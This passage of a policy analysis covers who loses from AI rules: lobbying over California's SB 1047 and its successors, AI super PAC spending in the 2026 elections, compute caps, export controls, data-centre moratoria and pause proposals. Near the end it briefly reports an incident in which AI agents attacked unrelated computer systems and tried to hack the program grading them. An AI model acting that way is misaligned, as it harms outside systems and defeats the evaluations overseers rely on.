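The number of senators voting against the bill rose from one to nine, even though the bill had become milder. The yes votes fell by only two, so on balance most of the new no votes came from senators who had not voted in May. Lobbying may well have persuaded some of them, but it didn't come close to defeating the bill in either house.

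### Open-source fears and the text of the bill

Much of the argument was about open-source AI, which here mostly means open-weight models. The bill would not have regulated small developers directly, although some opponents feared it would. A start-up or university that trained a model for less than $100 million had no duties under it. Anyone who adapted a large model also had no duties unless they spent more than $10 million on further training.

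Li warned that the shutdown requirement would devastate the open-source community, since developers cannot switch off copies on other people's computers. By the time of the veto, the bill did not require them to. The requirement covered only models that developers "directly control", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024).

Mark Surman, the president of Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, had a better-founded worry: he told Roll Call that a developer who had done all the proper tests could still be liable if someone else modified the model and caused harm. The duty of reasonable care did extend to modified versions of a model, so a company that published its weights could have been held responsible for some misuse of the copies. The Los Angeles Times, however, reported that liability, too, was limited to models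 under the developer's direct control.

The bill's duty applied only to the largest models, though, and a developer who had taken reasonable care would have met it. Surman exaggerated when he said the bill made "anybody who creates anything" responsible for the whole chain of innovation. The legal scholar Lawrence Lessig expected the bill to help open-source AI by making the models safer and so more attractive to use.

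The hardest fear to check was that Meta would stop publishing its Llama models, which users had downloaded more than 300 million times. Start-ups and researchers would then have borne part of the final burden, although the legal burden would have fallen on Meta. This was a prediction about Meta's behaviour, so no one could refute it by citing the wording of the bill, and Meta had an obvious interest in making it.

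Stoica predicted that Chinese open-source models would overtake American ones within a year if the bill passed. The bill didn't pass, but by late 2026 the best open-weight models were Chinese anyway. Any estimate of how much the bill would have hurt American open-source developers would have to use that outcome as its baseline.

### Why Newsom vetoed it

Governor Newsom of California vetoed SB 1047 on 29 September 2024. In his *SB 1047 Veto Message* (2024), he argued that a law aimed only at the largest and most expensive models could give the public a "false sense of security", because smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous. He also objected that the bill ignored how people used a model, and so applied strict standards to even the most basic functions of a large system. He mentioned that 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies were in California.

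Transformer's opinion piece *Gavin Newsom has caved to the billionaires* gives a blunter explanation. It says that Andreessen Horowitz had hired Jason Kinney, a confidant of Newsom's, as a lobbyist. It adds that Ron Conway, a major Democratic donor with stakes in OpenAI and Anthropic, reportedly lobbied hard against the bill, and that Newsom had presidential ambitions. This is evidence that opponents had access to the governor and that he had a motive to listen, but it doesn't establish that he would have signed the bill without their opposition.

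Transformer also accuses Newsom of ignoring his constituents. The polls mostly suggest that Californians liked the bill, but the results depended on the wording. The Artificial Intelligence Policy Institute, which favours regulation, found about 59% support in July and 70% in late August. The California Chamber of Commerce, which opposed the bill, found 28% support after telling respondents that small start-ups might pay tens of millions of dollars in fines for not obeying "state bureaucrats". Opinions that shift this much with the question probably put little pressure on a governor, much as Olson would expect of a large group whose members each have little at stake.

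In *Newsom Vetoes SB 1047*, the blogger thezvi attacked the veto message's reasoning, arguing that if developers may freely build a dangerous system and the law restricts only its uses, nobody can enforce those restrictions on the users, let alone on the system. Taken literally, Newsom's complaint about small models was also an argument for a broader law, which Meta, Google and Andreessen Horowitz did not want, though his worry about innovation was much closer to theirs.

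Other evidence suggests that Newsom had doubts of his own. At a symposium in May, before much of the summer's lobbying, he warned that California could put itself in a "perilous position" by over-regulating AI. With so much of the industry in his state, he had reason to worry about companies leaving even without pressure from investors. He signed 17 other AI bills from the same session, on matters such as deepfakes and data transparency, so he was not against AI laws in general.

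The opposition therefore probably made the veto more likely, but nobody can say by how much. The members of Congress may have mattered more than their small stake suggests, because their support let Newsom side with fellow Democrats and academics as well as investors.

### What survived in SB 53 and the RAISE Act

Exactly a year later, Newsom signed SB 53, a milder bill by the same sponsor. In December 2025, New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, which the state assemblyman Alex Bores and the state senator Andrew Gounardes had sponsored. She signed on condition that the legislature would amend it, and the version they agreed on is due to take effect in January 2027.

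| Clause | SB 1047, as vetoed | SB 53 | RAISE, as agreed in December 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who is covered | Developers of models above 10²⁶ FLOP that cost over $100 million | Developers of models above 10²⁶ FLOP, with heavier duties if revenue exceeds $500 million | Developers of models above 10²⁶ FLOP with revenue over $500 million |
| Safety plan | Required before training | Must be public | Must be public and "in detail" |
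| Duty to prevent catastrophe | Reasonable care | None | None |
| Ability to shut the model down | Required | Not required | Not required |
| Outside audit | Every year from 2026 | Not required | Not required |
| Reporting of serious incidents | Required | Usually within 15 days | Usually within 72 hours |
| State oversight | New nine-member board | Existing emergency services office receives reports | New office in the Department of Financial Services |

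The clauses missing from SB 53 are largely the ones that opponents of SB 1047 had attacked. Li and open-source developers objected to the shutdown requirement. Meta, Mozilla and the eight members of Congress objected to holding developers responsible for what other people did with their models. The members of Congress also called methods for reducing risk immature, and industry critics complained about the cost of testing. Anthropic wanted Wiener to drop the state agency proposed in the original bill, but not all oversight.

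By contrast, the whistleblower protections survived. The Markup had noted that Meta, Microsoft and Google said little about them in their long letters to legislators. CalCompute, a planned public computing cluster, also survived.

The threshold of 10²⁶ operations also survived in SB 53. Newsom had criticised SB 1047 for covering only the largest models, yet SB 53 still singles them out, so his objection to a size threshold can't have been decisive by itself. What survived matches the companies' complaints much better than it matches that part of his veto message.

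Some of this may have happened for reasons other than company opposition. After the veto, Newsom turned to a group of experts that included Li, and the resulting California report supported compute thresholds. He may have taken the group's advice. He may also have minded the threshold less once the duties attached to it were lighter. Companies complain about the most burdensome clauses, but a governor worried about costs would have cut those clauses even without the complaints.

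Opposition was also weaker the second time, and Anthropic endorsed SB 53 before the final vote, but the bill contained less for critics to oppose. Independent audits, one of the ideas missing from SB 53, returned in another form in September 2026, when Newsom signed two bills that set out a framework for independent audits of AI systems.

The changes in New York are easier to trace because they came after the legislature voted. The RAISE Act, as passed in June 2025, barred developers from releasing a model that posed an "unreasonable risk of critical harm" and allowed fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. Technology companies lobbied against it while Governor Hochul considered whether to sign, and she proposed rewriting almost all of it to follow SB 53.

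The legislators resisted and kept the 72-hour deadline and the new office. But they gave up the ban on risky releases and accepted a 90% cut in the fines, to $1 million and $3 million. They also agreed to define large developers by revenue instead of by spending on computing.

Hochul demanded these cuts, and the public record doesn't tie each one to a particular company. OpenAI and Anthropic both supported the final law. Hochul also had her own reasons to copy California, since developers can follow two similar laws more easily than two different ones. Eight days before she signed, President Trump gave her another reason when he ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws that it considered too burdensome. Even so, the timing and direction of the changes make it likely that the industry's lobbying weakened the law.

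### The money in the 2026 elections

Opponents of AI rules can also try to defeat the politicians who write them. In the United States they usually do this through a super PAC, a political committee that can raise and spend unlimited sums as long as it doesn't coordinate with the candidates it supports.

Leading the Future, the largest such network in AI, started in August 2025 with around $100 million. It wants light regulation and a single national standard that overrides state laws. *Here's how the candidates backed by AI super PACs fared* (Sataua, 2026) lists its main donors. The investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz gave $25 million each, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife, Anna, gave another $25 million.

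A rival network, Public First, wants stronger safeguards and has significant backing from Anthropic. According to *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026), Amodei himself gave it $1 million. Anthropic gave millions more to an associated non-profit, on the condition that none of it be spent on elections. AI super PACs of all kinds spent $79 million on 68 House and Senate seats.

Leading the Future's first big target was Bores, who was running for Congress in Manhattan. His AI legislation had angered the group's backers, according to *A New York House primary has become an AI industry family feud* (Brown, Izaguirre and Riccardi, 2026). The group spent more than $8.1 million against him in the June 2026 Democratic primary. Sataua puts Public First's spending in his favour at about $15 million, while Sledge's total of $21.3 million for the two networks implies closer to $13 million. On either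 figure, Bores's allies spent over 50% more than his opponents.

Bores lost to Micah Lasher, another state assemblyman, with 35% of the vote to Lasher's 39.1% when 87% of ballots had been counted (Strauss, 2026, *‘Mensch of Manhattan’ Lasher wins over Bores in fight for Nadler’s seat*). The gap was 4,284 votes, so Bores would have drawn level if 2,142 of Lasher's supporters, about 2% of the voters counted, had switched to him. Adverts could plausibly have changed that many votes. But the adverts supporting Bores could also have moved voters, so he might have done better or worse if neither advertising campaign had run.

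Lasher also had the support of Hochul, the retiring congressman Jerry Nadler and much of the local party establishment, and he campaigned on AI safety himself. Leading the Future punished the sponsor of a law it disliked, but it didn't obviously gain an ally in Congress. The result also isn't evidence that voters in the district opposed the RAISE Act.

After the primary, both networks spent far less. They had put $50.7 million into primaries, but by late October only 5% of their direct spending had gone to contested general-election races. Rick Claypool of Public Citizen, a campaign finance watchdog, told Sledge that AI companies had underestimated how much people hated data centres. Leading the Future eventually spent about $10 million on the general election, mostly on safe seats, and finished with just over $20 million unspent.

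These were some of the competitive races that attracted AI money:

| Race | Leading the Future and allies | Public First | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York 12th District, Democratic primary | $8.1 million against Bores | About $13–15 million for Bores | Bores lost, 35%–39.1% (partial count) |
| South Carolina, Senate | $4.8 million for Darline Graham (R) | None listed | Graham lost, 46.7%–51.1% |
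| Montana 1st District | $590,428 for Aaron Flint (R) | None listed | Flint lost, 45.7%–51.5% |
| Florida 25th District | $259,574 for Jared Moskowitz (D) | $857,426 for Scott Singer (R) | Moskowitz won, 51.5%–46.4% |
| Nebraska, Senate | None listed | $274,485 for Pete Ricketts (R) | Ricketts won, 50.3%–43.7% |

The South Carolina figure includes money from Building the Future, a super PAC that supports data centres. Annie Andrews, Graham's opponent, attacked Graham over the spending, calling her "Data Center Darline".

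### What a win or a loss can prove

Super PACs often advertise the share of their candidates who won, but they can raise that share by backing people who were going to win anyway. *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026) shows this with Fairshake, the cryptocurrency industry's main super PAC and a model for the AI groups. Fairshake claimed a success rate of about 92%. By White's count, it won 84 races: all 74 in which its candidate was the favourite and 10 of the 18 that were competitive. If its money had made no difference and the competitive races had been coin tosses, it could have expected 74 + 9 = 83 wins, one fewer than it got.

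Competitive races are more informative, but they can mislead too. *Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways* (White, 2026) reports that crypto and AI groups together had lost nine of the twelve competitive races called by the next morning, after spending $74.7 million on losing sides and $28.3 million on winning ones. A group may spend most where its candidate is already in trouble, so these losses don't show that the money was useless. Most of the money also came from crypto, so the totals are weak evidence about AI in particular. In Nebraska, for example, Fairshake spent almost $13.5 million on Ricketts's side, about 50 times as much as Public First.

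A backlash against AI could explain the losses. Chow (2026), in *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms*, attributes Democratic victories partly to anger over data centres, and the ballot measures are good evidence that the anger was real. But Democrats won control of Congress that night, and many Republicans would have lost even if no AI money had been spent. In the four general-election races in the table, party predicts the result better than the source of the money does. Singer, the Republican in Florida, lost with support from the network that wants stronger safeguards, while Moskowitz, the Democrat, won with support from the network that wants lighter ones.

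A better test would compare each candidate's result with a forecast made before the money arrived, or with the results of similar candidates who received none. Even a good estimate of the votes gained or lost wouldn't show whether the spending deterred other legislators from regulating AI, which may be its main purpose and which Bores warned about during his campaign. If he was right, some legislators would leave clauses out of their AI bills or not introduce the bills at all. To detect this, an analyst would have to check whether legislators who saw what happened to Bores then sponsored fewer or weaker AI bills than before.

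## Compute caps: chipmakers, data-centre builders and countries

Governments can limit computing power at four points, and different people lose at each. A cap on training runs restricts AI developers. A cap on clusters, which are sets of chips wired together, restricts the chips' owners, even if they never train a model. A cap on a country's computing power restricts its importers and the foreign companies that sell to them. A limit on data-centre construction restricts builders and landowners. Most supporters of construction limits worry more about electricity bills than about dangerous AI.

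No government has yet banned training runs above a given size, so the evidence on losses comes from American limits on chip exports and from moratoria on data-centre construction in states such as Maine and New York. These measures all had other purposes.

### The price of a threshold

To see whom a training cap reaches, it helps to turn FLOP into money:

cost = FLOP ÷ (useful operations per second × 3,600) × price per chip-hour

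An Nvidia H100 chip can perform about 989 trillion 16-bit floating-point operations (FLOP) a second. In a real training run it might reach 40% of that, or about 4 × 10¹⁴, because chips spend time waiting for data. At $2 per chip-hour, a run of 10²⁴ FLOP takes about 694,000 chip-hours and costs $1.4 million. A run of 10²⁶ FLOP costs about $140 million. These figures cover only the final run, not salaries, data or failed experiments.

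Newer methods make the same threshold cheaper to reach. With 8-bit numbers and 50% utilisation, an H100 performs nearly 10¹⁵ useful operations a second, and 10²⁴ FLOP costs about $560,000. Nvidia's later B200 is more than twice as fast, so the same computation would cost about $500,000 at $4 an hour, or about $1 million at $8 an hour. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues counts an 8-bit operation as a full operation, so a developer that switches to 8-bit numbers saves money but gains no allowance.

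Koopmanschap and Barten compare the thresholds in four proposals: the draft treaty, *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, *A Narrow Path* (Miotti and colleagues, 2025) and *Keep the Future Human* (Aguirre, 2025). The costs below use the original inputs of 4 × 10¹⁴ operations and $2, and the cluster sizes are converted from operations per second.

| Proposal | Training run banned above | Cost of that run | Run needs a licence or monitoring above | Cluster banned above | Cluster needs a licence or monitoring above |
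|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues | 10²⁴ FLOP | $1.4 million | 10²² FLOP | No ban | 16 H100s |
| *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* | 10²⁵ FLOP | $14 million | None given | None given | None given |
| *A Narrow Path* | 10²⁷ FLOP | $1.4 billion | 10²⁵ FLOP | About 10,000 H100s | About 100 H100s |
| *Keep the Future Human* | 10²⁷ FLOP | $1.4 billion | 10²⁵ FLOP | About 100,000 H100s | About 1,000 H100s |

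The strictest ban sets its threshold a thousand times lower than the loosest. How strict a proposal is also depends on its cap on clusters, not just its limit on runs. In *A Narrow Path*, the largest permitted cluster would need almost eight years to reach 10²⁷ FLOP at 40% utilisation, so the cap on clusters would stop a developer long before the cap on runs did. The largest cluster allowed in *Keep the Future Human* would reach 10²⁷ FLOP in under ten months.

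### Who is above each line

Few developers publish their training compute, but anyone can estimate it for an open-weight model by multiplying the number of weights by the number of tokens (word fragments) in the training data, then by six. By this estimate, training Meta's Llama 3.1, which has 405 billion weights, on about 15.6 trillion tokens took 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

| Line | Who has trained a model above it |
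|---|---|
| 10²⁶ FLOP | xAI, by outside estimates of its Grok 3 model, and almost certainly OpenAI, Google and Anthropic |
| 10²⁵ FLOP | The same companies and Meta |
| 10²⁴ FLOP | All of these, plus DeepSeek and Alibaba in China, Abu Dhabi's Technology Innovation Institute, the Swiss universities ETH Zurich and EPFL, and the Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit in Seattle |
| 10²² FLOP | Many more companies and academic groups, including BigScience, the international collaboration behind the BLOOM model |

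The Swiss universities' Apertus model has 70 billion weights and was trained on 15 trillion tokens, which took about 6.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. A ban on training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP would have stopped this public university project. Belfield expected frontier rules to affect only five to ten of the world's biggest companies, and thought no academic group could afford a frontier run. That is about right for a threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP but wrong for 10²⁴, which between 50 and 100 models had already passed by mid-2025, according to Scher and colleagues.

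The draft treaty would limit further training of each of those models to 10²³ FLOP, or about $140,000 of computing. Most start-ups that adapt a downloaded model spend far less. Above 10²² FLOP, or about $14,000, a developer would have to show inspectors its code and data and use only methods on an approved list. American and Chinese inspectors would both have to approve the run before it started. For a small laboratory, waiting for that approval could cost more than the computing. The treaty body could exempt applications it considered safe, such as medical technology and self-driving cars, even above 10²⁴ FLOP.

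The thresholds may also change. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) describes a proposal for member states to meet in Geneva at least once a year to review their threshold. Better algorithms have cut the compute needed for a given capability to about a third each year. After three more years at that rate, a government would have to lower a limit of 10²⁴ to about 3.7 × 10²² to keep blocking the same capability. That much compute costs about $51,000 at today's prices, so a rule that began with large companies would reach ordinary university departments. Scher and colleagues hope to prevent this by restricting research on algorithms as well, but researchers would then lose freedom that a cap on hardware alone would leave them.

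A limit on cluster size would also affect owners who don't train models. Sixteen H100s fit in two standard servers, and a hospital or a small cloud company might own more than that just to run existing models. The draft treaty would let large data centres stay privately owned but subject to inspection. Owners of smaller clusters might have to move their chips to a bigger site and use them remotely. Koopmanschap and Barten cite estimates that 10,000 to 30,000 data centres worldwide draw more than 0.1 megawatts, roughly enough for 100 H100s. Many contain no AI chips, so the estimate is closer to the number of sites inspectors would have to rule out than to the number whose owners would lose from a limit.

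### What chipmakers would lose

A cap on training need not leave chips idle, because they can still run existing models. How much demand it would remove depends on how developers divide their computing between training and running models. Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, reports that at least 73% of one frontier developer's compute spending in its 2026 accounts was for uses other than serving paying customers.

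Suppose a developer rents $10 billion of computing a year and uses $7.3 billion of it for research and other internal work, all of which a cap forbids. The cloud company would lose nothing at first if customers could use all the freed chips, and up to $7.3 billion in sales if they could use none. Gan quotes Anthropic's description of its compute as "a single, fungible pool", and Anthropic has told investors that demand usually exceeds its capacity. Both points suggest a loss towards the lower end. But Anthropic also warns that leased infrastructure may suit its needs poorly, and a cluster built for training might be an example. Prices would fall as the freed chips came onto the market, and businesses that use current models would gain.

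A cap on chip production has nearly the opposite effect on prices. The draft treaty would allow limits on annual output that leave room for replacing old chips and for "modest expansion". Koopmanschap and Barten cite a count of 20.2 million frontier AI chips worldwide. If chips last five years, replacing them takes about 4 million a year. Suppose the limit is 5 million a year and makers would otherwise have sold 10 million. Their unit sales would halve, but each chip would sell for more if demand for running existing models kept growing. Users would then bear part of the cost. Nvidia would still be worse off, assuming it already sets prices and output to maximise profit.

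### Nvidia's H20 losses

American export controls are the best measure so far of what a compute restriction costs a chipmaker. They are meant to keep advanced chips from China, so the chipmaker can still look for buyers in other countries. A worldwide cap, meant to limit AI development everywhere, would close those markets too.

Nvidia designed the H20, a weakened chip, to comply with earlier controls on sales to China. In April 2025 the US government told the company that it needed a licence to sell the H20 there. Nvidia warned investors of charges of up to $5.5 billion for stock and purchase commitments it could no longer use. It reported a smaller charge of $4.5 billion for the quarter to 27 April because it had reused some materials. It also said it had been unable to ship a further $2.5 billion of H20s that quarter and expected to lose about $8 billion of sales in the next.

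These three figures add up to $15 billion, but that total counts some of the loss twice. The $4.5 billion was mostly the cost of chips and parts meant for the sales that never happened. Nvidia would still have borne that cost if it had made those sales and received $10.5 billion for them. Its loss over the two quarters was therefore at most about $10.5 billion, and less if it avoided other costs or used its manufacturing slots for chips it could sell elsewhere. Nvidia was still growing quickly, and took in $46.7 billion in the second of those quarters, more than in the first.

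The loss also spread to suppliers and rivals. AMD, which sold a similar chip in China, warned of charges of up to $800 million. Samsung reported that its second-quarter operating profit had fallen by more than half, and gave the restrictions on AI chips for China as one reason.

Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, argued publicly and in meetings with President Trump that the controls would hand the Chinese market to Huawei. In July 2025 the US government said it would grant licences, and in August Nvidia and AMD agreed to give it 15% of their revenue from these sales in China. Lobbying could explain the reversal, given the timing, but so could the government's negotiations with China over rare-earth magnets. The Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, linked the H20 decision to those talks.

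Nvidia gained little at first, because Chinese authorities discouraged companies from buying the H20. In December 2025 Trump announced that Nvidia could sell China the much stronger H200, which the American government had previously forbidden, if the government received 25% of the proceeds. A Commerce Department rule put this into effect in January 2026, with licences decided case by case and shipments to China capped at half the volume sold to American customers. The rule kept a presumption of denial for Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips.

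### The country tiers of the AI Diffusion Rule

The AI Diffusion Rule, which the Biden administration issued in January 2025, came closest to a worldwide set of national compute caps. It divided countries into three groups. Eighteen close partners, including Taiwan, South Korea, the Netherlands, Japan and Britain, could import AI chips with few limits. China, Russia and others under American arms embargoes remained largely cut off. Most other countries could each import chips with the computing power of about 50,000 H100s between 2025 and 2027, with further allowances for small orders, approved companies and governments that signed agreements with Washington.

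Running 50,000 H100 chips takes roughly 50 megawatts. The United Arab Emirates, which was in the middle group, announced a 5-gigawatt campus that May, a hundred times as large. The approved-company route would have allowed more chips than the basic quota, but the gap helps explain why Gulf governments wanted the rule changed.

Many of the objections came from countries that regarded themselves as American allies. The middle group included Switzerland, Israel and 17 of the European Union's 27 members, among them Poland and Portugal. The European Commission complained that the United States should see the EU as an opportunity, not a security risk. Nvidia and Oracle attacked the whole rule, while Microsoft asked the new administration to remove the quotas on friendly countries. Anthropic, which buys chips rather than selling them, supported the rule and wanted it tightened.

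The Trump administration announced on 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to comply, that it would rescind the rule. It argued, much as the rule's opponents had, that the rule would have burdened American companies and damaged relations with dozens of countries by reducing them to second-tier status. Trump began a tour of the Gulf the same day, and large chip deals with Saudi Arabia and the Emirates followed within the week. Those deals gave him his own reason to drop the quotas, and he had already discarded other Biden policies on AI. The companies and allies that opposed the rule probably supplied the arguments and may have hastened the decision, but a new government might well have made it anyway. Because the quotas never applied, nobody can measure what they would have cost.

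Proposals for country-level caps would revive similar disputes. Belfield's "Secure Chips Agreement" would bar advanced chips from any country without an internationally certified system of AI regulation. The draft treaty would, by default, approve chip sales between members and refuse sales to non-members. A country could avoid these restrictions by joining, but it would then have to accept inspectors.

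### Taiwan, South Korea, the Netherlands and the Gulf

Trade figures give an upper limit on what a country could lose from a cap, because they include products unrelated to AI.

Taiwan is probably the country most exposed to compute caps. Its exports rose by about 35% in 2025 to $641 billion, largely because of AI servers and chips, and the United States bought almost a third of all its exports. TSMC's revenue that year was about $122 billion. The company attributed a share in the high teens to AI accelerators, or roughly $22 billion, which equals around 2.5% of Taiwan's GDP. This figure leaves out the Taiwanese companies that assemble servers, but it also overstates TSMC's contribution to GDP, because revenue includes the cost of imported machines and materials.

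South Korea exported $173 billion of semiconductors in 2025, 24% of its total exports. Only some of these were high-bandwidth memory for AI. Samsung and SK Hynix can switch production lines between high-bandwidth and ordinary memory, which was scarce in 2026 because so much capacity had gone to AI. A compute cap would reduce the chipmakers' profits, but buyers of phones and laptops would pay less.

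The Netherlands is exposed mainly through ASML, whose sales were €32.7 billion in 2025. A halt in growth hurts equipment makers more than chipmakers. For example, a chipmaker with 100 machines that each last 20 years buys five replacements a year, plus another 20 machines if it is expanding by 20% a year. If a production cap freezes its output, it sells as many chips as before, but its orders for machines fall from 25 a year to five. ASML would keep its income from servicing machines already in use, which is about a quarter of its sales.

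Under the draft treaty, the United States and China would both have to approve transfers of chip-making equipment, even between members, so either could block a sale by the Dutch company ASML to Taiwan or South Korea. Scher and colleagues suggest that Taiwan follow the treaty without formally joining, as it does with the nuclear non-proliferation treaty, under which it admits international inspectors. The Taiwanese and Dutch governments would bear heavy losses under an agreement whose terms the United States and China controlled.

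The Gulf states would lose as buyers of chips. In November 2025 the United States authorised the Emirati company G42 and the Saudi company Humain to buy up to 35,000 of Nvidia's advanced GB300 chips each. Both countries have cheap energy and money to invest, and they hope that AI will provide income as demand for oil declines. They could still run existing models for customers abroad under a cap on training, but a cap on their chip imports would block most of their plan to earn money from AI.

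No one has yet had to lobby against the draft treaty, since its drafters accept that there is no political will for it. Experience with the Diffusion Rule suggests that allied governments would object early if negotiations began, particularly those with smaller quotas than a neighbour.

### One town and Maine's moratorium

Construction moratoria are the only kind of compute limit that American states have imposed by order or come close to enacting. They cause real local losses but are weak limits on AI. New York's threshold is 50 megawatts, and a data centre just below it could hold nearly 50,000 H100s, enough to train a 10²⁶ FLOP model in about two months. Developers can also build in another state.

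In April 2026, Maine's legislature passed LD 307, a bill that would have stopped state and local permits for data centres of 20 megawatts or more until November 2027. Governor Janet Mills vetoed it. Her main reason, according to the veto letter (State of Maine, 2026), was a planned $550 million data centre in Jay, on the site of a paper mill that closed in 2023. Mills expected it to bring more than 800 construction jobs, at least 100 permanent jobs and substantial property tax revenue. The developer gave higher figures of up to 1,000 construction jobs and 150 permanent ones, according to Energy Connects' *Maine Governor Mills Vetoes Statewide Data Center Moratorium*.

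If some workers find other jobs, the income lost is less than the promised jobs would have paid. Suppose 800 building workers would have earned $80,000 a year for two years, or $128 million in all. If half would have found equally good work elsewhere, the loss is $64 million. It would be smaller still if the moratorium only delayed the project.

The bill's sponsor, Melanie Sachs, disputed the benefits. Budion (2026), in *Despite initial support, Legislature fails to override Mills’ veto*, reports that she found some of the permits were for an earlier project and that nobody would document the claims about water and energy. Sachs also said that town officials learned of the data centre only after she introduced her bill, whereas Mills wrote that the town had worked on it for two years.

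Jay's officials, the county commissioners and the regional chamber of commerce all wrote to Mills asking for an exemption. Emails described in O'Connor (2026), *Jay data center developer sought to give Janet Mills ‘cover’*, show that the developer solicited such letters to make the veto easier to defend. The Maine State Chamber of Commerce also asked for a veto, according to Bloomberg Government's *Maine Governor Rejects First-in-Nation Bill Pausing Data Centers*. On the other side, the campaign group Our Power helped organise nearly 6,880 letters from the public, according to Route Fifty's *Maine governor vetoes landmark data center ban* (2026).

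Opposition from one town and one developer probably decided the outcome, as one would expect from Olson's argument. Mills wrote that a moratorium was "appropriate" and that she would have signed the bill if it had exempted Jay. Consistent with this, she later created a data-centre council by executive order and signed a separate bill that denied data centres certain business incentives. But legislators had refused the exemption she asked for, which by her account would have saved the rest of the bill. After her veto, the House voted 72–65 to override, 20 votes short of the required two-thirds.

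In November 2026, after the veto, voters in several other towns, including Wells, Eliot and Wiscasset, approved local restrictions. That month two legislators announced a new plan to regulate data centres across the state (Butts, 2026, *Sen. Grohoski, Sen.-elect Warren announce plan for regulating data centers*). Some local governments support data centres and others oppose them, depending largely on whether they expect tax revenue or only noise and pressure on the water supply. The association Climate Mayors has published a model law for towns that want to set conditions on construction (Lawrence, 2026, *As data center backlash grows, a model law aims to give cities*).

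### Building unions in New York and beyond

New York's legislature passed a one-year moratorium in June 2026, also with a threshold of 20 megawatts. The bill's drafters had tried to win over the building unions by requiring union labour on data-centre projects, though this guarantee would be worth little to builders during the moratorium. Newsday (2026) reported that the state's Building and Construction Trades Council, which represents 200,000 workers, welcomed the clause but still opposed the bill.

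Governor Hochul left the bill unsigned and issued an executive order on 14 July. It pauses state environmental permits for data centres of 50 megawatts or more while officials study their effects, a study that Hochul expects to take about a year. The order has no fixed end date, according to Foley's *New York just pressed pause on large data center permitting* (2026). It does not apply to projects whose applications were already complete or to those that need only local permits. It also exempts some university research and Empire AI, a public computing consortium that Hochul had championed, according to MeriTalk SLG's *New York pauses new hyperscale data centers for up to one year*.

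The unions may have helped to raise the threshold from 20 to 50 megawatts, but they gained little from the change. Newsday reports that the order still covers most proposals waiting for a grid connection, and WAMC's *Hochul draws cheers, jeers over statewide data center moratorium* (2026) lists a 500-megawatt project among those likely to be affected. Hochul's staff said an order was the fastest way to act. Two days later, Aracich (2026), president of Long Island's building trades council, still argued in *Debate data centers on facts, not moratoriums* that the state's existing rules were enough.

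Elsewhere the unions have joined the companies. *AI giants, unions join forces for data center fight* (Nichols, 2026) describes the American Infrastructure Alliance, which receives money from OpenAI, Blackstone and SoftBank and has the support of the electricians', plumbers' and ironworkers' unions. The alliance campaigns in seven states and offers to accept standards for data centres if officials give up moratoria. It began in September 2026, so it is too early to judge its effect.

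Other unions expect to lose from the data centres. When Congress considered a bill to speed up building permits in late 2026, unions of dockworkers, flight attendants and nurses opposed it, while the building trades, such as electricians, who earn wages from building data centres, supported it (Johnson, 2026, *Major Unions Express Strong Opposition To BAAJA*). Some dockworkers and flight attendants fear that AI will replace them.

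### Electricity customers who gain

A large data centre may need new power lines and generators, and regulators decide who pays for them. Suppose a utility with a million households spends $600 million to connect a data centre. If the data centre pays $400 million, each household pays $200, which a moratorium would save them. If the data centre pays the full $600 million and then contributes $50 million a year to the upkeep of the existing grid, a moratorium would cost each household $50 a year. Households therefore gain from a moratorium mainly when the rules make them pay part of a data centre's costs, and changing those rules could protect them without stopping construction.

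Hochul's order does some of each, because it also requires data centres to generate their own power or pay a premium for using the grid. Technology companies signed voluntary "ratepayer protection pledges" with the White House in March 2026, similarly committing to supply or pay for the power their projects need. In the Alliance's own polling in Ohio, 67% of respondents had an unfavourable view of data centres and 18% a favourable one, but opinion reversed for data centres that came with promises of low electricity costs, jobs and tax revenue. The Alliance had an interest in that result, but it fits the idea that many opponents would accept data centres on better terms.

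Olson expected large groups such as customers to organise badly, yet customers have changed policy more than the building unions have. Legislators in 15 states had proposed moratoria by July 2026, according to *‘I wouldn't call it panic’* (Long and Webb, 2026). Only Maine's and New York's reached a governor, and neither governor signed. But Governor Hochul of New York then acted by order, and in August Governor Greg Abbott of Texas, who had courted the industry, halted approvals for new data centres. Both were responding to voters angry about bills and water as much as to any organised campaign. Bousquin (2026) reported in October, in *Megaprojects in the face of moratoriums*, that the largest cloud companies had kept building, so the restrictions may so far have moved more construction than they have prevented.

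A national moratorium would prevent builders from moving projects to another state. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez have introduced a bill to stop all new data-centre construction in the United States until AI safeguards are in place, and Sanders lists "existential threats" among his reasons. Frank Pallone of New Jersey, the senior Democrat on the House energy committee, has also endorsed a federal moratorium. Josh Gottheimer, another New Jersey Democrat, objects that it would hand the lead in AI to China. Under such a bill, builders in Texas would lose work as well as those in New York, and data-centre developers in the Persian Gulf states would be among the most likely to gain.

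## Pauses: investors, suppliers and people waiting for benefits

The losses from a pause depend on how strict it is. Under a full halt, such as the one in the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues, developers stop training frontier models and need far fewer new chips. Under a slower pace, training continues, but developers must meet safety conditions before each advance. Under a short wait, a developer that finishes a new model must wait some weeks before using it to help build its successor. The developer's chips can stay in use during the wait, so its suppliers lose almost nothing.

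### Amodei's two proposals

Amodei published his first essay on pacing on Saturday 12 September 2026. He wanted to slow down because AI was playing a growing role in building its own successors, and because of an incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. In that incident, a swarm of AI agents attacked computer systems unrelated to its task and tried to hack the program that graded it.

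Amodei proposed three steps. Frontier developers would give outside evaluators the same kind of access as employees. Companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress. Democratic governments would then seek a similar understanding with authoritarian ones. Anthropic committed to the first step without waiting for anyone else. The second may break competition law, because competitors would be agreeing to slow down together. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Trump rejects AI slowdown days after CEOs called for it* that Amodei therefore asked Washington for an antitrust waiver.

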